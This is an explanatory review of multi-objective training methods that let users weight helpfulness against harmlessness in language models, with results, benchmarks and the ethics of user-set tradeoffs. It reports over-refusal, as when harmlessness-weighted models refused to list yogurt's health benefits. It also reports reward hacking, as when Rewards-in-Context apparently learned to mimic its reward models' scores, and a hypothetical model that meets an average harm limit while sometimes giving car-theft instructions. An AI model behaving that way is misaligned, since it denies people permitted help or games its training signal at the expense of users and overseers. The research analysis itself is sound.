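Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution as training proceeds. Each prompt begins with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. For example, it defines helpfulness as a thorough, professional and detailed response. Training then looks for parameters θ that solve

max over θ, min over α, of the average of w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M,

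where w comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. The part that chooses α is called the adversary, because it favours the weights on which the model does worst. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts, generate answers and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate gᵢ, the effect of raising αᵢ on the average score, and multiply αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where η sets the step size. This makes weights with low scores more common.
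3. Draw weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted reward with the usual drift penalty.

The adversary adjusts a distribution over w because the single worst w could jump from round to round. It also uses smoothed ranks instead of raw scores, so an objective with larger numbers cannot dominate its choices. The language model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so the effect of an 80% setting depends on the scales of the reward models.

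A low score does not always mean poor training. In the blood-test example, the best attainable weighted score is 1 at either extreme but only 0.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would choose weights near the middle even if the model could not improve there. Lee and colleagues treat the update as a heuristic, and found that the adversary did concentrate on mixed weights rather than extremes.

They trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails (a dataset with many harmful requests), and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared MAESTRO with separate training runs and with four methods that use less compute. The table shows the results for BeaverTails. All figures except compute are averages over five repetitions. "Worst setting" is the lowest weighted score among the 11 weight settings tested for harmlessness and helpfulness.

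| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 101.94 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 |
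| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's fronts also matched or beat those of the separate runs. The 11 separate runs and the two runs behind the rewarded soups took about 9.3 hours each, while MAESTRO needed only one run of similar length. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO covered more of the front for humour and helpfulness than any of the three fixed distributions.

On summarization, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had almost the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47). The two reward models, for summary quality and faithfulness, barely conflicted. With a different summary reward model, MAESTRO produced nearly the same outputs at every setting, and even the results of the separate runs varied only slightly.

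### What moving the setting changes

Lee and colleagues show how MAESTRO responded to a question about which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear, among others, and called hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave a similar list without the largest animals and advised the user to check local laws and get the right licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologized and declined to answer.

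Raising the weight on harmlessness from zero to half adds useful advice and removes little. Hunting with a licence is legal in many places, but a user who then moves the control to "100% harmless", hoping for a more careful answer, gets no answer.

This happens because the model learns whatever the reward model scores as harmless. On HH-RLHF, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalized them.

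Lee and colleagues tested how much the results depended on particular reward models by rescoring all the methods' existing answers with models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but Rewards-in-Context dropped sharply, and its front lay far inside those of the methods that used reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that it had learned to reproduce the scores of its own reward models rather than the qualities those scores were meant to measure. The comparison is cleaner on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right.

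The model could also follow percentages for a pair of objectives it had not been trained on. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it responded to weights on humour and helpfulness, and the reverse also worked. Its answers covered four to five times the range they had covered with the same prompts before this training.

### Separate models again

Two other recent methods return to training a model for each setting. ParetoHqD, by Gu and colleagues, takes the best score in the dataset on each objective as the coordinates of an ideal point. It draws a line from there towards the point that lies a fraction wᵢ of the way up each objective's range. It then trains Llama-2 7B on just 100 answers near both the line and the Pareto front, and repeats the process with answers the models have generated.

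With two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, this line is the set of points where the two weighted shortfalls in the Chebyshev rule are equal. In the blood-test example, the line for equal weights runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and the balanced answer C at (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum can select.

For harmlessness and helpfulness, Gu and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for Rewards-in-Context. They also counted answers that repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. These made up 7% of ParetoHqD's answers and 42% of those from Rewards-in-Context. The researchers attribute such failures to the weighted sum, but their own test suggests that the choice of data is responsible. When they used the weighted sum to select an equally small training set, 6.7% of answers failed in these ways after the first stage, compared with 6.1% when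 they used the line.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, address a different problem, which arises when objectives pull equally hard in opposite directions and training stalls. Suppose a change would help one objective by 1 and hurt the other by 1. At equal weights the effects cancel. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, multiplies the loss by

2/(1 + e^(S/τ)),

where S is the gain to the other objectives and τ is a constant. With S = 1 and τ = 0.5, the loss counts for only 24% of its size and the change goes ahead. They argue that accepting temporary losses leads to better compromises later. If harmlessness is the losing objective, however, the rule discounts harm most when the gain in helpfulness is largest.

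The method fixes w for each training run, so each tradeoff appears to need its own model. On Llama 3.1 8B, with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, a language model judge gave the method an average of 7.49 out of 10 and Rewards-in-Context 6.49. The sample answers are less impressive. Asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the model answered yes, because such costs are unfair, and then recommended paying all fees required by law. Tan and colleagues say that answers become more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises, but in one example with that weight at 0.9, the model replied that it did not understand the question.

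### Conflicting comparisons and small models

Each of these teams found that its own method worked best, but their results for the older methods conflict. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups in tests by Gu and colleagues and by He and colleagues, but a smaller one in tests by Lee and colleagues. Gu and colleagues measured 132 GPU hours for Rewards-in-Context and 924 for rewarded soups, while Lee and colleagues measured about 20 and 19. The ranking seems to depend heavily on the prompts and on how each team set up the competing methods.

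Most of the models are also small and several years old. MAESTRO, ParetoHqD and the main tests of MOC used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and Pareto-Lenient Consensus used versions with 8 billion and 1 billion. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained a SteerLM-style model with 2.8 billion parameters to compare with its own method. The largest trained models of known size have 70 billion parameters. They are versions of Llama 2, which NVIDIA trained with SteerLM in 2023, and Llama 3, which it trained with SteerLM 2.0 in 2024. Before training, LLaMA-2-7B barely responded to percentages in a prompt, so almost any control was an improvement. A current large model follows written instructions far better and may need less special training, but these experiments can't show how accurately it would follow a change from 60% to 70%.

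## Testing whether the setting does what it says

Suppose a user moves the weight on harmlessness from 0.6 to 0.7. The harmlessness score may not rise, or it may rise much more or less than the user expected. The answers may also change in ways the user didn't ask for, such as getting longer. Even if the scores move as intended, the user may not notice the difference, or may dislike it.

Researchers usually test their methods by plotting a front and comparing hypervolumes. If each point is labelled with its weights, the plot shows whether the scores move with the setting. It can't show whether they move by the right amount, because a weight of 0.7 doesn't specify a score. The plot also leaves out every quality that has no axis. The scores usually come from reward models or other language models, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would think. This is still true when researchers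 rescore the answers with unseen reward models, as Lee and colleagues did for MAESTRO.

### How MODPO builds in the tradeoff

One of the closest looks at what a setting does used multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, developed to avoid reinforcement learning. With two objectives, it needs raters' comparisons for one, such as helpfulness, and a reward model for the other. Let y₁ be the answer that raters found more helpful, y₂ the other answer, and

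d = log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

This number measures how far training has raised the odds of y₁ relative to y₂. The loss follows in three steps:

1. In the exact solution of the training problem, βd equals the gap in reward between the two answers. With a weight of w on helpfulness, that gap is wh + (1 − w)m, where h is the gap in helpfulness and m is the gap in the second score.
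2. Solving for h gives h = (βd − (1 − w)m)/w.
3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick y₁ with probability σ(h). Training therefore minimizes the average of −log σ((βd − (1 − w)m)/w).

At w = 1 this is ordinary direct preference optimization. At lower settings, the second score can outweigh the raters' preference. Suppose y₁ is one point more helpful than y₂ but two points less harmless. The target for βd is w − 2(1 − w), which is 0.4 at w = 0.8 and −0.5 at w = 0.5. Training therefore makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂ at w = 0.8 and less likely at w = 0.5.

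In theory, MODPO produces the same models as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. On a safety task it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, but it still requires training a separate model for each setting.

Zhou and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and plotted only the results on a front, to keep the plots readable. Such a plot shows that training passed through good tradeoffs, but not that the finished model at each setting offers one. Reward models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

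### Objectives that need no control

A control is useful only if the objectives compete. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether developers can tell, before training with MODPO, which objectives compete. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, and trained the verbosity pair in both directions.

They took two measurements for each pair of objectives. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in the data, excluding ties, on which the two objectives favour different answers. The score correlation is calculated on answers from the reference model, which here had only learned to imitate the more helpful answers. The model writes one answer to each of 400 prompts, and ArmoRM scores each answer on both objectives. A positive correlation means that answers that score well on one objective tend to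 score well on the other.

The last column of the table counts the objective weights at which MODPO improved both scores over the reference model.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Settings that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | All five |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | All five |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | Two of five |
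| HelpSteer verbosity, longer preferred | −0.162 | 0.226 | One of six |
| HelpSteer verbosity, shorter preferred | 0.162 | 0.774 | None |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | None |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | None |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | None |

For HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every setting, so users had nothing to trade. The setting even had the opposite of its intended effect, since a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness raised the helpfulness score from the reference model's 0.621 to 0.702, but a weight of 0.8 raised it only to 0.668. The model trained at 0.1 was also the best of the five on correctness, so it was the best choice for every user. Tsoi and Dönmez call offering a control in such cases "a false choice".

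Concision did compete with helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness. At 0.8, they averaged 217 words and scored 0.696. The reference model's answers averaged 202 words and scored 0.621.

The same weight can have a different effect when the training data changes. In one test, the researchers trained the verbosity reward model only on pairs in which the more helpful answer was also less verbose. At a weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose to 0.691 while the verbosity score stayed level with the reference model's. The main correctness result also depended on keeping long examples. When the researchers dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, which removed about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, both scores fell below the reference model's at weights of 0.6 and above.

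### Long answers and repeated phrases

On UltraFeedback, the second score fell at every setting, even though high correlations and fairly low conflict rates had suggested that the objectives would improve together.

One possible explanation was that some of the answers were long and repetitive. The reference model averaged 234 words, while one of the instruction-following models averaged 972, and 97% of its answers repeated some four-word sequence. The researchers therefore had all the models answer again, with a penalty on repetition and a ban on reusing any sequence of four tokens. For UltraFeedback, average length fell by 59%, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For HelpSteer, length fell by 49%, but the average scores barely changed.

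With repetition suppressed, the honesty and instruction-following models beat the reference model on both scores at every setting, as expected from the measurements. The truthfulness models still scored below it on truthfulness. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. But even then, the setting gave users little control. In the honesty pair, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the helpfulness score only from 0.544 to 0.554.

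Tsoi and Dönmez caution that the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so they cannot tell whether the new answers were better or ArmoRM just scores repetition lower. Length may also still affect the scores. Even after the change, the UltraFeedback models wrote two to four times as many words as the reference model, and ArmoRM's builders found that most of its unadjusted scores rise with verbosity.

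The researchers conclude that the two measurements work for ratings from people, as in HelpSteer, but not for ratings from GPT-4, as in UltraFeedback. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings correlate more closely with response length. This is weak evidence about AI ratings in general, because the comparison includes only one dataset of each kind, and the HelpSteer models also started from a different language model and trained for more steps.

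### Settings between the trained ones

A developer who has trained models at a few settings can cover the settings in between by using the nearest model or by merging the parameters of the models on either side. Tsoi and Dönmez tested both shortcuts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then trained five more at the midpoints to compare with the shortcuts. A lower harm score is better.

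| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness, trained | Harm, trained | Helpfulness, merged | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −2.24 | −2.37 | | |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 | | |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 | | |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 | | |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 | | |
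| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |
| 1.0 | 8.48 | 13.20 | | |

Excluding the midpoint at 0.5, merged models differed from directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 for helpfulness and 1.18 for harm. The nearest trained model differed by 1.06 and 2.32. When the only trained models available were those at 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest one differed by 2.01 and 2.79. The researchers conclude that merging models and using the nearest trained one are both useful shortcuts, but that neither reliably matches direct training.

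The directly trained models are a doubtful standard, though. Among the original six, both scores rise steadily with the weight on helpfulness, but the midpoints break the pattern. A user who moved from 0.6 to 0.7 to get more helpful answers would get less helpful and more harmful ones. The model at 0.8 also does better on both scores than the one at 0.9, as does the model at 0.2 compared with the one at 0.1. Each model comes from a single training run, so these reversals may be chance differences between runs. If so, some of the measured gap is noise in the directly trained models. At 0.3 the merged model beat the directly trained one on both scores, but the difference still counts as a gap in the study.

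### Benchmarks for steerability

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with different values, define a test that would catch such reversals. Let f be a scalarization, such as the linear rule, and let M_f be the model when set to f. The model is steerable over a set of rules if

f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′) for all f and f′ in the set.

A user who wants a particular tradeoff should do best by asking for it. The MODPO models at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 fail this test because a neighbouring setting is better on both scores. The HelpSteer correctness models fail too, since someone who cared mostly about helpfulness would do best by asking for correctness.

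A model that gives the same answers at every setting passes, because both sides of the inequality are then equal. A "trade-off steerable benchmark" must therefore also measure how well the model does on the objectives. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding up f(M_f) over all the rules, but a high total does not prove that the control works. In the car-theft example, a model that gives the full instructions at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and refuses at (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.74 at each setting. A model that always gave an answer scoring (0.75, 0.75) would score higher, at 0.75, without responding to the setting.

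In 2024 they knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models, and they noted that the idea does not suit people who believe that values cannot be traded off. *Steerable Pluralism* has since built two related benchmarks that use target levels instead of objective weights. Each question comes with answers whose attribute levels are known, and the model has to pick the one closest to a target such as high correctness and low verbosity. One has 500 questions from HelpSteer2, and the other has 336 moral questions with answers labelled for six concerns, including care, fairness and authority.

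The paper's method, few-shot comparative regression, gives a language model five similar questions with scored answers. The model scores all the candidate answers side by side on each attribute, and a fixed formula picks the answer whose scores are nearest the target. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method chose correctly 68.4% of the time on HelpSteer2, where guessing gives 50%, and 58.9% on the moral questions. Describing the target in the prompt and letting the model choose gave 57.2% and 54.8%. Prompted models had particular trouble with low targets because they tended to pick the better answer even when the target called for the worse one. These benchmarks test whether a model can recognize an answer with the requested levels, which is probably easier than writing one.

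### Overshooting and side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts, and separated requested changes that were too large or too small from changes that weren't requested. They used fixed formulas to score each text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length from 0 to 1. Each request named three of these four qualities, using plain instructions such as "make this slightly more formal".

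The researchers treat the original text, the requested text and the actual rewrite as points in a four-dimensional space. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect measure is the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. Miscalibration is then 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the side-effect measure is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71.

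This example's side effect is close to the median of 0.718 they found for Llama 3.3 70B over 2,048 requests. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.667 for the 8B version, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Llama 3.3 70B also made larger errors on requests that went against common patterns, such as making a text harder to read but less formal.

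Better prompts improved calibration but did little to reduce side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest one improved both but took more computation. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning reduced an 8B model's average miscalibration from 0.99 to 0.29, while side effects barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16. The untrained model's side-effect score was artificially low because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged. Rewarding only calibration more than doubled side effects, and rewarding only the absence of side effects made calibration much worse.

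These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The same two measures would suit SteerLM and other methods that take target scores. They are harder to apply to objective weights, which don't set a target to compare the output with. A developer could still check for side effects by tracking length, refusals and other qualities at every setting, as Tsoi and Dönmez did for length and repetition.

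### What people notice and want

No published experiment appears to have let people set the weights on a vector reward's objectives and then judge the resulting answers. The closest studies gave people sliders for single qualities. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people planned purchases, trips and meals with a chatbot. In one version, a slider from −100 to 100 moved the suggestions between opposites such as budget and luxury by adding a scaled vector to the model's internal state. Two other versions inferred the setting, one from the user's choices between sample answers and the other from the conversation.

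With the slider, the chatbot's suggestions correlated at 0.46 with the preferences participants had stated beforehand, compared with 0.11 for prompting alone. But participants did not rate the slider significantly higher than prompting for satisfaction or sense of control, though such a small study could easily miss a real difference. The version that used sample answers matched stated preferences best on average, at 0.59, but it set one participant's preference firmly to "budget", and that participant then had to ask repeatedly for more luxurious gifts.

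The system in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) generates several drafts of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns these differences into sliders. In a test with 16 people, the sliders reduced mental effort and frustration compared with prompting, and participants felt about as successful with either method. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. A fixed list of objectives may therefore omit qualities that users would value once they saw them.

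Other recent experiments are just as small. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) gave 16 people, mostly researchers and others with technical backgrounds, a slider for the complexity of a chatbot's language. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared adjustable preference controls with ordinary prompting among 12 people who used language models daily.

There is more evidence on whether people's stated priorities match the answers they like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. They then talked with chatbots and rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt. A statistical model given no information about the individual correctly predicted 65.8% of the time which of two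 answers a person would rate higher. Adding the person's stated priorities did not improve the predictions.

Answer length, which the survey had not asked about, was strongly associated with the ratings. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. People who said an attribute was important did, however, give higher ratings to chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it. They did not favour answers that scored higher on simple text measures of the attribute, such as the number of warnings for safety. A user's idea of safety may likewise differ from what a safety reward model measures.

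The chatbots were from 2023, and people who rate fixed answers may behave differently from people who can adjust a control and see the result. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest testing direct questions about length and other visible features as a way to learn what people want.

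## Who decides what when the user sets the tradeoff

### The case for choosing late

Developers who train on a single score usually find the proportions by trial and error. They assign rewards and penalties, train the model, watch how it behaves, and change the numbers until the result is acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls this process "semi-blind" because it covers only a few of the possible tradeoffs and may miss much better ones. In an example the guide takes from mechanical engineering, one team used a single reward to train a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later team compared several ways of combining the two goals and found some controllers that beat the first team's.

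The guide also objects that engineers end up making decisions that belong to someone else. An engineer who writes the reward for a dam's control system has to guess how the government values irrigation against flood risk and how the system will respond to the reward. Doubling the reward for electricity may not double the amount generated. If the government could compare finished plans, it would know what it was giving up with each one.

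Separate scores also make a decision easier to question afterwards. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. With a single score, the only explanation is that swerving would have lowered the total by, say, 3.451. With separate scores, the owner can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner may think the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, in which case the score needs improving, or that such a small risk was worth taking, in which case the weight needs changing. The owner couldn't tell which was wrong from a single total.

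Rame and colleagues apply these arguments to language models. They add that a model trained on one tradeoff serves an imagined consensus user, at the expense of marginalized groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Training on their combined judgments favours direct answers by more than 60 to 40. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives the direct answer about 98% of the time. If users could set the tradeoff themselves, the other 40% could ask for the answers they prefer.

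Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement because people with minority preferences gain and the majority loses nothing. That is plausible for formality or length, but it assumes that one person's setting doesn't affect anyone else. It also assumes that the control works for people with minority preferences, which overall figures can't establish. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two equally large groups, one that chooses option A 80% of the time and another that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would still match the overall 50/50 split but would be badly wrong about both groups.

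### What the developer settles first

Suppose a chatbot has a control for helpfulness, and a user sets it to 0.4. By then, the developer has already made at least six choices that affect the answer:

1. Which qualities get a score. NVIDIA left creativity and humour off HelpSteer's list, so no setting of its attributes can ask for them. Sorensen and colleagues describe the number of objectives, and how broadly to define each one, as a difficult design decision.
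2. Whose ratings define each quality. This can be a very small group. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, report that about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for Bai and colleagues' assistant. Five contractors supplied half the data for WebGPT, an early question-answering system from OpenAI.
3. The scale of each score, which determines how much one point counts at a given weight.
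4. Which settings to train on. A user who asks for one that was rare in training may get a poor version of it.
5. Which settings to allow, including whether to permit negative weights.
6. The default. It applies to everyone who never opens the menu, and to every objective that a user leaves alone.

The car-theft question shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose the chatbot also scores brevity, giving 0.2 to the full instructions, 0.4 to the general overview and 1.0 to the one-sentence refusal. The other scores stay the same. In every row of the table, the user sets helpfulness to 0.4 and leaves the other weights at their defaults.

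| The developer's choices | Full instructions | Overview | Refusal | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining 0.6 on harmlessness, all scores from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.58 | Overview |
| Remaining 0.6 split equally between harmlessness and brevity | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 | Refusal |
| As in the first row, but helpfulness scored from 0 to 5 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 0.74 | Full instructions |

In the second row, the refusal scores higher because it is short. In the third, the instructions score higher because a point of helpfulness is easier to earn. The user's 0.4 is the same in every row, so it doesn't show this difference.

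### The relocation objection

Critics can therefore argue that user control does not take the tradeoff away from developers. It only moves the developers' decision to a place where fewer people will look for it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Users can weight objectives only after someone else has chosen and scored them.
2. These earlier choices can change the answer even when the user's weights stay the same.
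3. Users have no part in the earlier choices.
4. Therefore, control over the weights gives users no real control over the tradeoff.

The first premise is true by definition, since a weighted sum must have terms. The table supports the second, and so does MAESTRO's refusal to answer the hunting question, which reflected what its reward model scored as harmless. But the size of the effect varies by objective. Anyone can count the words in an answer, so a developer has little room to redefine brevity. Harmlessness depends much more on who rates the answers and what instructions they get.

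The third premise describes current practice, and developers could change it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that the design of an AI system is political because what the system represents, what it optimizes and who oversees it affect people with different interests and unequal power. The paper calls for channels through which affected people can object to a design and get it changed, and it treats dissent as useful feedback. A developer could, for instance, offer several harmlessness scores based on different groups' ratings and let users pick one. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include, so participation can reduce the developer's share of the decision but not remove it.

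Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because control comes in degrees. In the first row of the table, a user who raises helpfulness to 0.8 gets the full instructions instead of the overview, and the developer does nothing to cause the change. A developer who fixes the tradeoff before training chooses the objectives, raters, scales and weights. Letting users choose the weights gives them part of that control.

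The harder problem is responsibility. Rame and colleagues complain that setting the tradeoff early shifts responsibility from the people affected to the engineers. By the same reasoning, setting it late shifts responsibility to the users. If the chatbot in the third row explains how to steal a car, its developer can point out that the user chose the setting, even though the scale of the helpfulness score determined the outcome. When the developer fixes everything, the tradeoff is clearly the developer's.

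Blaming users is fair only if they could have known what the setting would do. They can't learn this from a label such as "0.4 helpful". Sample answers at each setting would help, as would a published account of the objectives, raters and scales. With this information, outsiders could also work out which part of a bad answer came from the options offered and which from the user's choice, though users would still not be responsible for the options themselves.

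### Users who leave the default alone

Even when users can set the tradeoff, the developer chooses it for everyone who keeps the default. It is unclear how many chatbot users change their settings, but if only one in ten did, the developer would still be choosing for the other nine.

Users who do choose their own weights have to judge hypothetical tradeoffs, which Roijers and colleagues point out can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. This concern is worth taking seriously because, in the PRISM data, people's stated priorities did not help Chen and colleagues predict which answers those people would like.

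Kirk and colleagues describe several ways that recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news, make people's tastes more uniform. People rate only what the system has shown them, so their ratings partly reflect its earlier suggestions, and their behaviour can drift toward whatever the technology does by default. If chatbots have a similar effect, a developer who sees that few users change a setting cannot conclude that they approve of the default, because it may have shaped what they now expect.

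One partial solution is to let people choose between sample answers instead of asking them for numbers. This worked better on average than the slider in *Steerable Chatbots*. Software can also infer what people want from their behaviour. Gârbacea favours this because it spares users from repeating instructions, but insists that users be able to view, correct and delete any inferences.

Inferring users' preferences also has drawbacks. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) observe that stating a preference engages people in conscious reflection, while inference treats them as passive. They also expect more profiling and privacy intrusions when a system learns about users indirectly. The more of the tradeoff the system infers, the more of the decision returns to its developers.

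Still, a fixed tradeoff is no better for people who leave the control alone, since they get the developer's choice either way. The control matters most to people whom the default fits badly. Kirk and colleagues note that this may also be unfair, because members of minority groups may have to do the most adjusting to get a usable product, and their unpaid effort benefits the company.

### Harm to other people

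A user who steals a car with a chatbot's help harms the car's owner, who had no say in how much weight the user gave to harmlessness. Letting the user choose that weight treats the owner's loss as one of the user's own priorities. If the user sets the weight to zero, the loss has no effect on the tradeoff.

Most supporters of personalization accept the objection and narrow their proposal. Kirk and colleagues suggest that, under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, people could personalize a model as long as they harm nobody else. Similarly, Gârbacea would let users adjust behaviour that mainly affects them, such as tone, length and format, but would keep behaviour that affects others, including factual accuracy, the same for everyone. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users fall in between, and Gârbacea would allow personalization in these cases only with safeguards.

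The line between what users can adjust and what must stay the same is not entirely clear, because Gârbacea's list of what must stay the same also includes content that could harm the users themselves. Mill's principle would normally leave that choice to them, so an adult who wants frank advice about a risky diet could adjust the chatbot under Mill's principle but not under Gârbacea's list.

A developer can keep users from controlling how much harm to others is allowed by replacing the harmlessness weight with a minimum score, as Agnihotri and colleagues do. If answers must score at least 0.6 for harmlessness, the full instructions for stealing a car, which score 0.1, are unavailable at every setting. The user's weights then determine only whether the model gives the overview or the refusal.

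A limit of this kind protects car owners only if it applies to every answer. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also studies problems in which the limit applies to a long-run average. Suppose a model maximizes helpfulness, has no drift penalty, and must average at least 0.6 for harmlessness on the car-theft question. Its best strategy is to give the overview five times out of six and the full instructions once:

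5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.6.

The model meets its limit exactly, and one person in six still gets a manual for car theft.

### Narrower views

Users who can adjust a chatbot to match their own outlook may see fewer views that challenge it. Kirk and colleagues list this among the risks to individuals and to society. They rely mainly on research into social media, where people choose material they agree with, the system learns to supply more of it, and users come to overestimate how many others share their views. Language models pose a further risk because they tend to echo opinions expressed in the prompt. Gârbacea adds that a system that satisfies people's present values too well may leave them with few occasions to revise those values.

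Personalized models may narrow public debate by leaving each person's opinions unchanged, but a single model for everyone may also narrow it by pulling people toward the same position. Gârbacea cites evidence that heavy use of language models makes people's opinions more alike. After prolonged exposure to a model, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions.

Neither body of evidence comes from people who adjusted objective weights, and the risk probably depends on what the objectives are. A control for agreement with the user could easily trap someone in a political bubble, while a control for length or reading level is unlikely to. Gârbacea suggests requiring personalized models to keep a minimum diversity of viewpoints, and notes that many people would prefer not to be in a filter bubble. The requirement is sensible, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints to include,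 so it adds another choice made before the user is involved.

### Personalization within bounds

These replies all let users choose freely inside limits set by others. Kirk and colleagues called this arrangement "personalisation within bounds" in 2023 and divided the authority for it into three tiers:

1. Model providers, the companies that make language models available, block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence.
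2. Model providers, or the companies that build applications on their models, add restrictions and requirements of their own. A company might rule out rude replies, for example, or require several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis.
3. Users choose whatever the first two tiers leave open.

No tier can override the one above it. If a model provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither an application nor its user can restore it. The 2024 version of the proposal gives the law a more explicit role and assumes that companies will set different limits within it. One developer might let users personalize a model toward far-left or far-right values, while another permits only positions near the political centre. For a chatbot with objective weights, the law could require a minimum for harmlessness. The company would choose the objectives, the permitted range and the default, and the user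 would choose w within that range.

Rame and colleagues endorse the idea and suggest that the ingredients of a rewarded soup could set the bounds. If a provider carefully inspects each reward and merges only models trained on those rewards, users can reach only mixtures of those models. But a user who puts all the weight on one ingredient gets that model unmixed, so the bounds are no tighter than the most permissive ingredient, and a model trained on helpfulness alone may be very permissive.

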